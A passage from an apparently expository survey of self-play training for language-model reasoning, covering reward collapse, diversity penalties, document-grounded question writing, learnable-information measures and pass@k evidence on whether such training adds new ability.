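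The number of problems also complicates the comparison in *Survive or Collapse*. A strict gate makes the pool smaller as well as cleaner, and the smaller size could itself have delayed the collapse of a solver rewarded for agreement. An experiment with pools of equal size could separate the two effects.

### Changing the labels or the update

Other researchers are more optimistic about repairing agreement rewards:

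- *M-GRPO* (2025) adds votes from a second copy of the model whose parameters follow a moving average of the first's. The labels then change more slowly, though a mistake that both copies make can still win.
- *Stabilizing Unsupervised Self-Evolution of MLLMs via Continuous Softened Retracing reSampling* (2026) replaces the pass-or-fail vote with a graded reward for how common an answer is, and argues that this slows collapse in models that handle images as well as text.
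- *Co-RL* (2026) takes each model's labels from another model. A more accurate partner can correct a mistake that the solver's own votes would reinforce, provided the two don't share the same error.
- *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps the voting reward but excludes the tokens of the final answer from the update, so that training changes only the reasoning. It offers a proof that this eliminates the collapse onto one answer for every problem.

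The agreement reward in *Survive or Collapse* is also graded, and it failed without the gate, so grading alone isn't enough when the pool contains invalid problems. Pu and colleagues tested none of the other three remedies. Their statement that the gate matters "regardless of reward design" is based on tests of only two rewards for each role.

He, Zuo and colleagues favour rewards from outside the model, such as those from code execution or proof checking. Their own experiment, however, relied on the model's verdicts. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and then judged its own solutions with a separate prompt. This worked much better than rewarding the model's confidence, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two prompts they tried.

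### What a validity check lets through

A program can run without errors and still be a wrong solution. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested how much filtering helps when no reward checks correctness. Over five rounds of 5,000 samples each, they fine-tuned four code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, on code that the models had written. One filter kept only code that compiled, and others relied on the model's own judgement of its code.

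For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the compilation filter raised the share of runnable training samples from 33.4% to 89.8%, but the model's HumanEval+ score still fell from 37.2% to 9.8%. Without a filter, it fell to 4.3%. All the models ended below their starting scores under every filter. The models learned by imitation, without rewards for correct answers, so these results don't contradict the stable runs in *Survive or Collapse*. They do show that checking whether code is valid can't replace checking whether it is correct.

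A model that filters its own code can also fail to remove bad samples. Song and colleagues prove that if the model is equally likely to accept any of its own code, filtering leaves the mix of good and bad code unchanged. In their clearest case, the model's acceptance scores rose while its programs became less correct. Test results were more mixed. Filtering by the model's own judgement gave Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B a final HumanEval+ score of 12.2%, higher than with the compilation filter, but on MBPP+, another set of programming tasks, it scored 7.1% compared with 12.7%.

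### The ceiling under a strict gate

Training can also stall without collapsing. In the Python run with the gate on and grounded rewards for both roles, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 updates, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It rose more slowly until about update 440, as the solver practised on problems already in the pool, and then stopped improving.

Late in the strictly gated run with intrinsic rewards, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool, or about one new problem per update of 128 proposals. Pu and colleagues found that a small leak didn't raise this share. They attribute the shortage to a requirement that problems match the solver's level, not to the validity check, and suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

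## How self-written problems run out of variety and new information

A model can stop learning from a pool of problems even if every problem is valid and has the right answer. A proposer can keep earning a difficulty reward by writing one kind of problem repeatedly. In the SOAR experiments, such a reward cut the variety of problems by about 70%.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of repetition is a main reason R-Zero improves for a few rounds and then declines.

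### Old questions in new rounds

R-Zero already penalizes near-copies, but Li and colleagues find two gaps in the penalty. It compares a question only with others in the same batch, so a type of question that earned a high reward in one round can return in the next without penalty. It also compares only wording, using BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences two texts share. For example, one question might ask how many rabbits are on a farm, given the number of heads and legs, and another how many motorcycles are in a car park, given the number of vehicles and wheels. These questions share few words, but the solver sets up the same pair of equations for both.

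In their R-Zero run, the penalty fell steadily while the questions became more alike, both within a round and across rounds. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones and labeled 71% as duplicates at first and 84% by the end. These levels are probably too high, because the instructions were to count questions that use the same technique, and any unclear cases, as duplicates. Part of the increase would also occur even if the proposer didn't change, because the store of earlier questions grows each round, which makes a close match more likely.

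Yu and colleagues saw a different problem with surface measures when they reran R-Zero. The variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 updates, then rose again. But by then the questions had become much longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs regardless of its content. The later questions were also harder, which they attribute mainly to the added length.

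### Remembering questions and comparing solutions

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's training loop and changes how it measures repetition. A separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python function that would solve it, with neutral variable names and the numbers kept separate from the logic. Another model converts each function into a list of numbers, and the system compares these lists. The farm and car park questions should then have nearly identical lists.

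The system also stores the questions from all earlier rounds whose largest group of matching answers fell within a set range. The proposer pays a penalty for resembling them:

$$P = 0.5\,[\,s_{\max} - 0.5\,]_+ + 0.5\,[\,s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25\,]_+$$

Here s_max is the similarity to the closest stored question, s_mean is the average similarity to all of them, and the + sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.25, which is half of the system's maximum difficulty reward of 0.5. The first term discourages copies of a single question, and the second discourages topics that the proposer has already covered heavily. The store also supplies 30% of the solver's training questions, so that the solver keeps training on older skills.

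The table shows R-Diverse's average mathematics scores in percent. The third column leaves out one of the seven tests, AIME 2025.

| Round | Qwen3-4B, seven tests | Qwen3-4B, without AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 49.0 | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 58.1 | 54.7 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| 5 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 56.5 |

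By the fifth round, R-Zero had fallen to 42.9% on the 4B model, almost back to where it started, and to 53.1% on the 8B model. R-Diverse clearly avoided this decline, but it is less certain that its average score rose steadily. On the 4B model, its AIME 2025 scores over the five rounds were 11.7%, 2.2%, 6.3%, 16.0% and 11.0%. Without that test, its average was flat from the second round to the third and dipped in the fourth.

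Both changes helped. The 4B model scored 49.6% without the memory and 50.5% without the comparison of code, so either change alone seems to prevent most of R-Zero's decline.

These results don't prove that lost variety caused the decline, because R-Diverse, like R-Zero, takes its labels from majority votes. R-Zero's labels became less accurate each round, and Li and colleagues don't report how accurate R-Diverse's were. The penalty on repetition might help by keeping the proposer away from questions on which the solver repeats the same mistake. The stored questions might help because their labels date from earlier rounds, when R-Zero's votes were more reliable. Running the same comparison with an executor or a proof checker instead of majority votes would show whether lost variety caused the decline.

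Some of the questions were also impossible. Li and colleagues print a series of number theory questions, one per round, to show how they grew more sophisticated. The first asks for the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The fifth defines n as a number for which dividing a certain quantity by any divisor of n leaves a prime remainder. No number qualifies, because 1 divides every number and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime.

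The comparison of code can't detect such questions, because its prompt tells the coding model to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question and write code for that. The comparison also ignores some real differences in difficulty. Li and colleagues give three questions of one type as an example of repetition. The first is to find the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and the answer, 3, is obvious. With 3, 5 and 7 instead, the answer is 54, which takes some work to find, so a solver might learn something from that question and nothing from the first.

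### Requests that become strange

Rewarding a proposer for novelty and difficulty may also favour nonsensical questions unless something else rules them out. Such questions rarely resemble earlier ones, and a solver usually does badly on them.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had this problem with open-ended requests in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both wrote the requests, as proposer, and answered them, as solver. A separate model trained on human preferences scored the answers, and the proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score. In some experiments, the exchange eventually turned into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one preference model, for instance, the solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not they called for code.

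Kuba and colleagues then added a quality score to the rewards of both roles. The original model, kept frozen, checks seven criteria, such as whether the request is clear and whether the user would like the answer, and gives one point for each one met. They say that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

Their published comparison shows a milder effect than this history suggests. It used a better preference model, and the version without the quality score didn't collapse. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to the AlpacaEval requests against the original model's answers. If the original model were compared with itself, it would win about a third of the comparisons and draw another third.

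| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of requests | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
| Alpaca requests, then self-play without the quality score | 40.0% |
| Alpaca requests, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

The last gain, from 40.9% to 43.1%, is about 18 more wins on the 805 requests. Fourteen of them came from a group of 80 conversational requests. Performance got worse on another group, which contained typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues think the proposer's orderly style of request explains this, and name greater variety as a goal for future work.

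The quality score doesn't keep requests sensible either, at least in the published examples. After 500 updates, the proposer wrote a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it wrote a request for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The solver's answer put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the surface pressure, when it is about 11 times. None of the score's seven points depends on whether an answer is true.

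### Model collapse and the reply to it

The concern that a model deteriorates when it learns from its own output is older than these systems. Shumailov and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) trained successive generations of models, each on text written by the one before, and called the resulting decline model collapse. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and later generations produced less varied and less accurate text.

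Chance alone can start this process. If 1% of a model's texts are about beekeeping and the next model trains on a random 100 of those texts, there is a 37% chance that none is about beekeeping (0.99¹⁰⁰). In that case, the next model has no examples of the subject, and neither does any model after it. Each model also copies the previous model's mistakes and adds its own.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this result depends on discarding the old data. The damage stays limited when each generation's text is added to the original human data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while accumulating the data keeps the error below about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow. Because the original data stay in the pool, beekeeping can't vanish from it,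 although its share shrinks.

Reinforcement learning with a verifier differs from both settings because the solver isn't trained to imitate everything it writes. Training makes answers more likely if they pass an executor or proof checker, so wrong answers don't build up from one generation to the next in the same way. Checking only that code compiles is much weaker, and models trained to imitate their own code still got worse with that check.

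But a verifier checks only the answers and does not keep the problems varied. If the proposer stops writing about geometry, its other problems still receive accurate rewards, and nothing brings geometry back. The proposer can therefore still lose topics, much as beekeeping was lost in the earlier example. Systems that vote on answers are closer to the original setting, because the model also produces their labels.

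R-Diverse's store of old questions resembles accumulation, but it contains only questions that the model wrote, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that real data stay in the pool.

### Learnable information

Liu and colleagues argue that a self-evolving system keeps improving only if its problems contain more learnable information each round. They propose a way to measure how much a solver could learn from the questions, which counting similar questions doesn't measure.

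Their definition starts from data compression. Suppose someone wants to describe a set of data X as briefly as possible, by first writing down a model P that predicts the data and then listing whatever the model fails to predict. The best model is

$$P^{\star} = \arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

where |P| is the length of the model's description and the second term is the length of the corrections. The choice is restricted to models below a certain size that use a limited amount of computation. The length of the best model, |P*|, is the learnable information, for which Liu and colleagues use the recent term "epiplexity". The corrections are what still looks random to a learner with those limits.

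A million repetitions of "01" contain almost no learnable information, because a very simple model predicts them perfectly. A million coin flips also contain almost none, because no model can predict them better than chance. A useful set of problems lies between these extremes, with patterns that take some effort to find. The amount of learnable information also depends on the learner, since a large model may find a pattern that looks like noise to a small one.

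Liu and colleagues estimate the quantity by training a model on the data. For each token, they take the model's loss (its prediction error, in bits) when the token first appears in training and subtract its loss after training. They then add up the differences. If the loss is 2 bits on each of 100,000 tokens at first and 0.5 bits after training, the estimate is 150,000 bits.

This way of counting helps to explain how a model can learn from problems it wrote itself. In classical information theory, rearranging what a model already contains creates nothing new. But when computation is limited, a calculation can be much easier in one direction than in the other. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, while recovering them from the product may take far too long. Abduction tasks have the same asymmetry, because running a program is easier than working back from its output to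 an input. The solver therefore still has to learn how to find the answer, even though the program already implies it.

Liu and colleagues set out what they consider necessary for continued improvement:

- **The proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver.** Writing and checking problems is often easier than solving them, so a model can train a solver that is better than itself. But gains in solving have to feed back into the other roles, or the problems become too simple.
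- **The model's capacity must grow.** A model with a fixed size and a fixed limit on its reasoning can absorb only so much, so they suggest adding parameters or allowing longer reasoning over time.
- **The system must look for information outside itself.** They want the proposer to choose documents in response to the solver's failures, because a fixed collection of texts starts out too hard and later becomes routine.

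The reasoning is sensible, but requiring a constant increase seems too strict. A solver could keep improving as long as each round contained something new to it, even if no round contained more than the last.

The experiments were small. In one, models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on problems in the style of *Absolute Zero*. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information. As the solver grew, the measured amount of this information first rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to large models memorising the data. This complicates the advice to keep adding capacity.

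In the other experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model went through nine rounds of training with the *Absolute Zero* method. The table gives the average reward in the first and last rounds, and the lowest and highest estimates of learnable information across all nine.

| Task | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Learnable information (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (write the program) | −0.30 → −0.15 | −0.78 → −0.33 | 76 to 474 |
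| Abduction (find an input) | 0.15 → 0.94 | −0.15 → −0.46 | 49 to 183 |
| Deduction (predict the output) | −0.04 → 0.32 | −0.07 → 0.04 | 45 to 160 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rising rewards can hide a lack of progress in the problems. They write that rewards rose on all three tasks, but the proposer's reward for abduction fell. The abduction results are a good example of problems that no longer give the solver anything to learn. By the last round, the solver got nearly every abduction problem right. An invalid proposal loses one point and a valid one never earns less than zero, so the proposer's average reward of −0.46 means that at least 46% of its proposals were invalid. Most of the valid ones must have earned little, because the solver almost always solved them.

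The estimates of learnable information are harder to interpret because they jump between two levels instead of changing gradually. For induction, every value is either about 76 or about 460 to 474, and the other tasks show a similar pattern. The learnable information in the problems is unlikely to change sixfold in one round and then change back. The procedure trains for several passes over the data and takes the estimate from whichever pass gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the data could change which pass is used and give a very different estimate.

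Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure hasn't yet been widely validated and that learnable information isn't always useful. For example, the vocabulary of an invented language would score well but wouldn't help anyone to program. They also haven't built a system that meets their conditions and shown that it keeps improving, so the case for the conditions rests on argument and some support from systems that bring in outside material.

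### A few thousand human examples

Yu and colleagues' R-Few adds human-written questions to R-Zero. It uses either 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions with answers taken from the web. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt contains zero to five of these examples. The solver trains on both human-written and self-written questions with pass rates between 30% and 70%.

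The table gives each method's average score over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full WebInstruct collection. SPICE writes its questions from documents.

| Method | Human-written material in training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| *Absolute Zero* | Prompts only | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | Prompts only | 48.2% | 53.7% |
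| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 questions with answers | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 questions with answers | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 questions with answers | 54.3% | 56.0% |

With the 8B model, R-Few slightly outperformed General-Reasoner while using a twentieth as many human questions. Its whole lead comes from one test, AMC, where it scored 72.3% to General-Reasoner's 64.8%. Without AMC the two are almost level, which is still a good result for R-Few with so few questions. With the 4B model, General-Reasoner was well ahead.

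R-Few's questions also kept a stable length and variety during training, unlike R-Zero's. The human examples probably help with this, since they show the proposer what an ordinary question looks like. But Yu and colleagues didn't train a solver on the 2,300 or 11,600 human questions alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from guiding the proposer and how much from giving the solver good questions with reliable answers. When they tested R-Few without training the proposer, the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0% to 68.0%.

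People can also partly control what the model learns by choosing the examples. When Yu and colleagues took the human questions from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, and mathematics questions also helped in many others. R-Few uses thousands of labelled questions, so it clearly does not work without data, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### An archive of problems

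*DéjàQ* (2026) tries to preserve variety by evolving a collection of mathematics problems during training. The model changes the story or the mathematical structure of existing problems, and the system favours varied problems that the solver sometimes gets right.

An archive can preserve a type of problem after the proposer stops writing it, which a penalty on near-copies doesn't guarantee. But rewriting only a problem's story risks the kind of repetition that Li and colleagues describe. The archive adds no information by itself, because everything in it comes from the model and the starting problems. If people wrote those starting problems, the system has used human data, even if the model wrote all the later ones.

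### Documents and search

SPICE draws on a large collection of documents. The proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer appears in it, and the solver has to answer without the document. The label therefore comes from a text that people wrote, not from a vote. As Yu and colleagues present it, the proposer's reward for a valid question is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

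where v is the variance of the solver's results. A question that the solver gets right half the time has a variance of 0.25 and earns the full reward of 1. One that it never gets right has a variance of zero and earns only 0.04.

SPICE did better than R-Zero with both models in the table, and better than R-Few with the smaller one. Yu and colleagues copied SPICE's scores from its original paper but ran R-Zero and R-Few themselves, so differences of a point or so may not mean much. Documents supply both new subject matter and better labels, and we can't tell from these scores which matters more.

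*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine for English Wikipedia. The proposer looks up passages and writes a question with an answer. Some questions need a single fact, while others need up to four linked steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The solver makes five attempts, and the proposer gets the highest reward when exactly one of them matches its answer. The prompt requires the passages to support the answer, but no separate check confirms that they do. Yue and colleagues accept that some answers will be wrong or ambiguous.

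Dr. Zero also reduces the compute needed to train the proposer. The usual method writes four questions from each starting prompt and has the solver attempt each one four times, which takes 20 rollouts. Dr. Zero writes one question per prompt and compares its reward with those of other questions that need the same number of steps, so it needs only six rollouts.

The tests cover seven sets of questions, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Dr. Zero averaged 32.6%, almost the same as the 32.7% for Search-R1, an earlier system that trained on human-written questions and answers. Dr. Zero did better on all three sets of one-step questions and worse on all four sets that need several steps. With the 7B model, it averaged 37.2%, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1.

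Access to documents explains only part of this, because the way a system turns them into questions matters too. Yue and colleagues gave R-Zero the same search tool, and it averaged only 25.6% with the 3B model. They found that earlier methods mostly produced one-step questions even when they could search.

Dr. Zero's models plateaued even with access to a whole encyclopedia. Over three rounds, the 3B model's average rose from 30.4% to 31.9% and then 32.6%, while the 7B model's rose from 36.6% to 37.2% and then fell to 36.0%. Further rounds brought little or no improvement. The system sometimes encoded the same text differently from one search step to the next, which made training unstable, especially for the 7B model, and may partly explain the plateau. Dr. Zero also rewards the proposer only for format and difficulty, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend rewarding it for looking up subjects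 that the solver doesn't know.

*Dr. Zero* uses the phrase "without training data" in its title for its search agents, but its text claims only that nobody wrote questions or answers for the training, which is true of both Dr. Zero and SPICE. Both systems still learn from text that people wrote, so neither is a zero-data system in the sense of *Absolute Zero*, where the model started from one trivial program.

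## What the reported gains show about reasoning ability

If a model's accuracy rises after training on problems it wrote itself, it may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved some of the time. Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, rises in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers compare the model's pass@k before and after training. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for this comparison k is in the tens or hundreds.

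### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The table shows a solver before training and two possible results of training.

| Solver | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training, B unchanged | 90% | 2% | 46% | 99.7% |
| After training, B less often solved | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

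Pass@1 almost triples in both cases. Pass@256 stays the same if B's pass rate doesn't change, because the solver could already solve both problems given enough attempts. It falls by 38 points if B's pass rate drops to 0.1%, because the solver then usually fails all 256 attempts at B. GRPO could easily cause this drop. At a pass rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so B rarely affects the training, while the updates for A change parameters that B also depends on.

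*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if the trained model can solve a problem outside the starting model's boundary. No experiment can apply this definition literally, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability and would eventually produce nearly any answer. In practice, researchers count a problem as outside the boundary if the starting model fails to solve it in some feasible number of attempts, so the result depends on that number.

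### The starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the pass@k test to models trained with RLVR on human-written problems. Several of these researchers also worked on *Absolute Zero*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and Llama-3.1-8B with their trained versions. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

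With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

Yue, Chen and colleagues also argue that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the starting models. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

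$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in a solution, and each p is the probability the model assigns to one of those tokens, given the problem and the earlier tokens. Under the starting model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the starting model's own solutions. But this comparison used only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a decisive token with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token with a probability of 1. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that the starting model would have produced the decisive step.

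Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, instead raised the whole pass@k curve, including at large k. Yue, Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR does not.

### The same test on *Absolute Zero* models

The result might not carry over to self-play, where the proposer keeps changing the problems. Chae and colleagues therefore ran the test on *Absolute Zero* versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters, allowing up to 512 attempts per problem on two programming benchmarks and up to 2,048 on AIME 2024 and 2025. The trained models again did better with few attempts, and the starting models did better with many. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the curves show neither new ability nor a clear loss. The researchers suggest that varied self-written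 problems may preserve more of the original ability than ordinary RLVR does, but their curves don't include a model trained on fixed problems for comparison.

The solver's entropy fell during training, which is consistent with the model concentrating on fewer kinds of answer. The proposer's entropy also fell but stayed above the solver's.

Chae and colleagues also counted the parameters that training left exactly unchanged. In the 7B model, *Absolute Zero* left 46% of parameters unchanged, compared with 94% and 98% in two models trained with RLVR and 3% in Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Self-play therefore changed more of the network than RLVR did. The reason may be that self-play trains the model both to write problems and to solve them, but the published models also differ in their data and training settings. A parameter counts as changed however small the change, so these figures don't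 measure how much the model learned.

The same paper offers a proof that self-play can't escape the limits of the starting model. It describes an update as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

where w is a weight that depends on the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its weight. This is true, but real models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero. For answers that are merely very unlikely, the proof limits how much each update can multiply their total probability. A limit of 1.1 per update would still allow growth by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 updates.

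The formula also treats each problem separately, but training on one problem changes a model's answers to others. The *Absolute Zero* models, for example, improved at mathematics after training only on programs.

### Problems that did become solvable

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a clear counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning only makes known solutions more frequent. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of 100 test puzzles from the Manufactoria-HAS family, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 other puzzles from the family, it solved all 100. Its average pass rate before training was probably below 0.024%, since all 12,800 attempts failed, so the change is hard to call an improvement in reliability.

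*h1* (2025) reports a similar result for a model trained on school-level GSM8K problems joined into longer and longer chains. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in its training, the model clearly beat its starting version even at k = 128. Training on ordinary GSM8K problems did not have this effect.

A solver may gain the ability to solve a long problem just by becoming more reliable at each step. Suppose a problem has eight steps and the solver gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes all eight in about 0.007% of attempts, so pass@128 is below 1%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the solver completes the whole problem 43% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that RLVR can build new composite abilities by improving sub-tasks the model already solves.

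A proposer could in principle supply such sub-tasks. SOAR's exercises raised pass@32 on problems that the solver had failed 128 times, which is among the better evidence that self-written problems can expand the set of problems a solver can solve. But SOAR measured only up to 32 attempts, and the starting model might have matched the trained one if given a few hundred.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain at larger k with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, the researchers used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then continued with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The teacher supplied information that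 the model didn't have, so the result agrees with what Yue, Chen and colleagues found for distillation. It doesn't show that a model can make the same gain from problems and solutions it writes itself.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) presents training examples that models failed to learn even though their attempts occasionally earned a positive reward.

### How few words training may need to change

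*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (late 2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right after ordinary RLVR but wrong before it, when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. Early training mostly taught the model to format its answers. A further 2,000 updates raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking, so longer training also improved its reasoning.

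In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. At 256 attempts, the trained model no longer led, scoring 61.4% compared with 61.6% for the starting model.

Another experiment combined the two models. The starting model wrote each answer, but the trained model's most likely next token replaced the starting model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the full gain. Just making the starting model begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised pass@1 to 13.2%. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on which tokens are used and where.

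With 256 attempts, the combination of the starting and trained models solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than the trained model alone (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points). Its lead over the starting model was similar but could be due to chance. Training had taught the model some useful choices but also made its answers more alike, and the trained model's pass@256 reflects both effects. This makes a flat pass@k curve weaker evidence that a model has learned nothing new. Each attempt by the combination takes more compute because it runs both models at every token.

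### Training on small puzzles and testing on large ones

Another way to look for new ability is to train on small problems and test on larger ones of the same kind. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, both would be knights, but then Ann's statement that Bob is a knave would also be true, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight. A puzzle with two people has four possible combinations of knights and knaves, and one with eight people has 256.

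The model was given puzzles about two or three people, without the answers, rather than writing its own. It made eight attempts at each puzzle and judged every attempt 16 times. In the standard setting, an attempt counted as good or bad only if at least 60% of its verdicts agreed. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model to favour the good attempts. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with the true answers in place of the model's verdicts. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on puzzles of each size.

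| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, then a round on 4–5 people | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True answers, then a round on 4–5 people | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

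Practice on small puzzles helped with large ones, but the gains soon shrank. The second round on the same puzzles added 2.6 points overall and the third only 0.8, which is less than the variation between test runs. Pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 stayed between 77% and 79% throughout. The model became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve within 32 attempts.

Qi and colleagues report that training on the model's own verdicts still falls 8 to 13 points short of training on true answers. The 13-point figure compares one round of training on the model's own verdicts with two rounds on true answers. When the number of rounds is equal, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. Poor verdicts explain only part of why the model struggles with large puzzles, because a model trained on small puzzles with true answers still solved only 21.4% of the largest ones.

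The results depended heavily on the model. Gemma 3 12B, which revised its answers in response to its own criticism, reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. The 1B model improved from 7.8% to 8.4% at best. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% with true answers. The weaker models couldn't judge their own work well enough. Before training, even the 4B model judged only 55 of 100 sampled attempts accurately, when half of the attempts were correct. These limits matter most for systems like R-Zero that have no outside check, and less for *Absolute Zero*, where an executor supplies the verdicts.

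### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a different kind of reward in each run. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, and 29.1 points with correct rewards. The random and wrong-answer rewards often did little for Llama and OLMo models.

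One proposed explanation for the gains from random rewards is that GRPO's limit on how far a single update can change a probability happens to favour outputs that are already common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run, and it tends to be more accurate when it reasons this way. Random rewards made it do so more often.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) attributes the gains to contaminated tests instead. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the exact remaining text more than half the time, so it had probably seen the test in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Both explanations could be true, since random rewards could strengthen both a useful habit and the recall of familiar problems.

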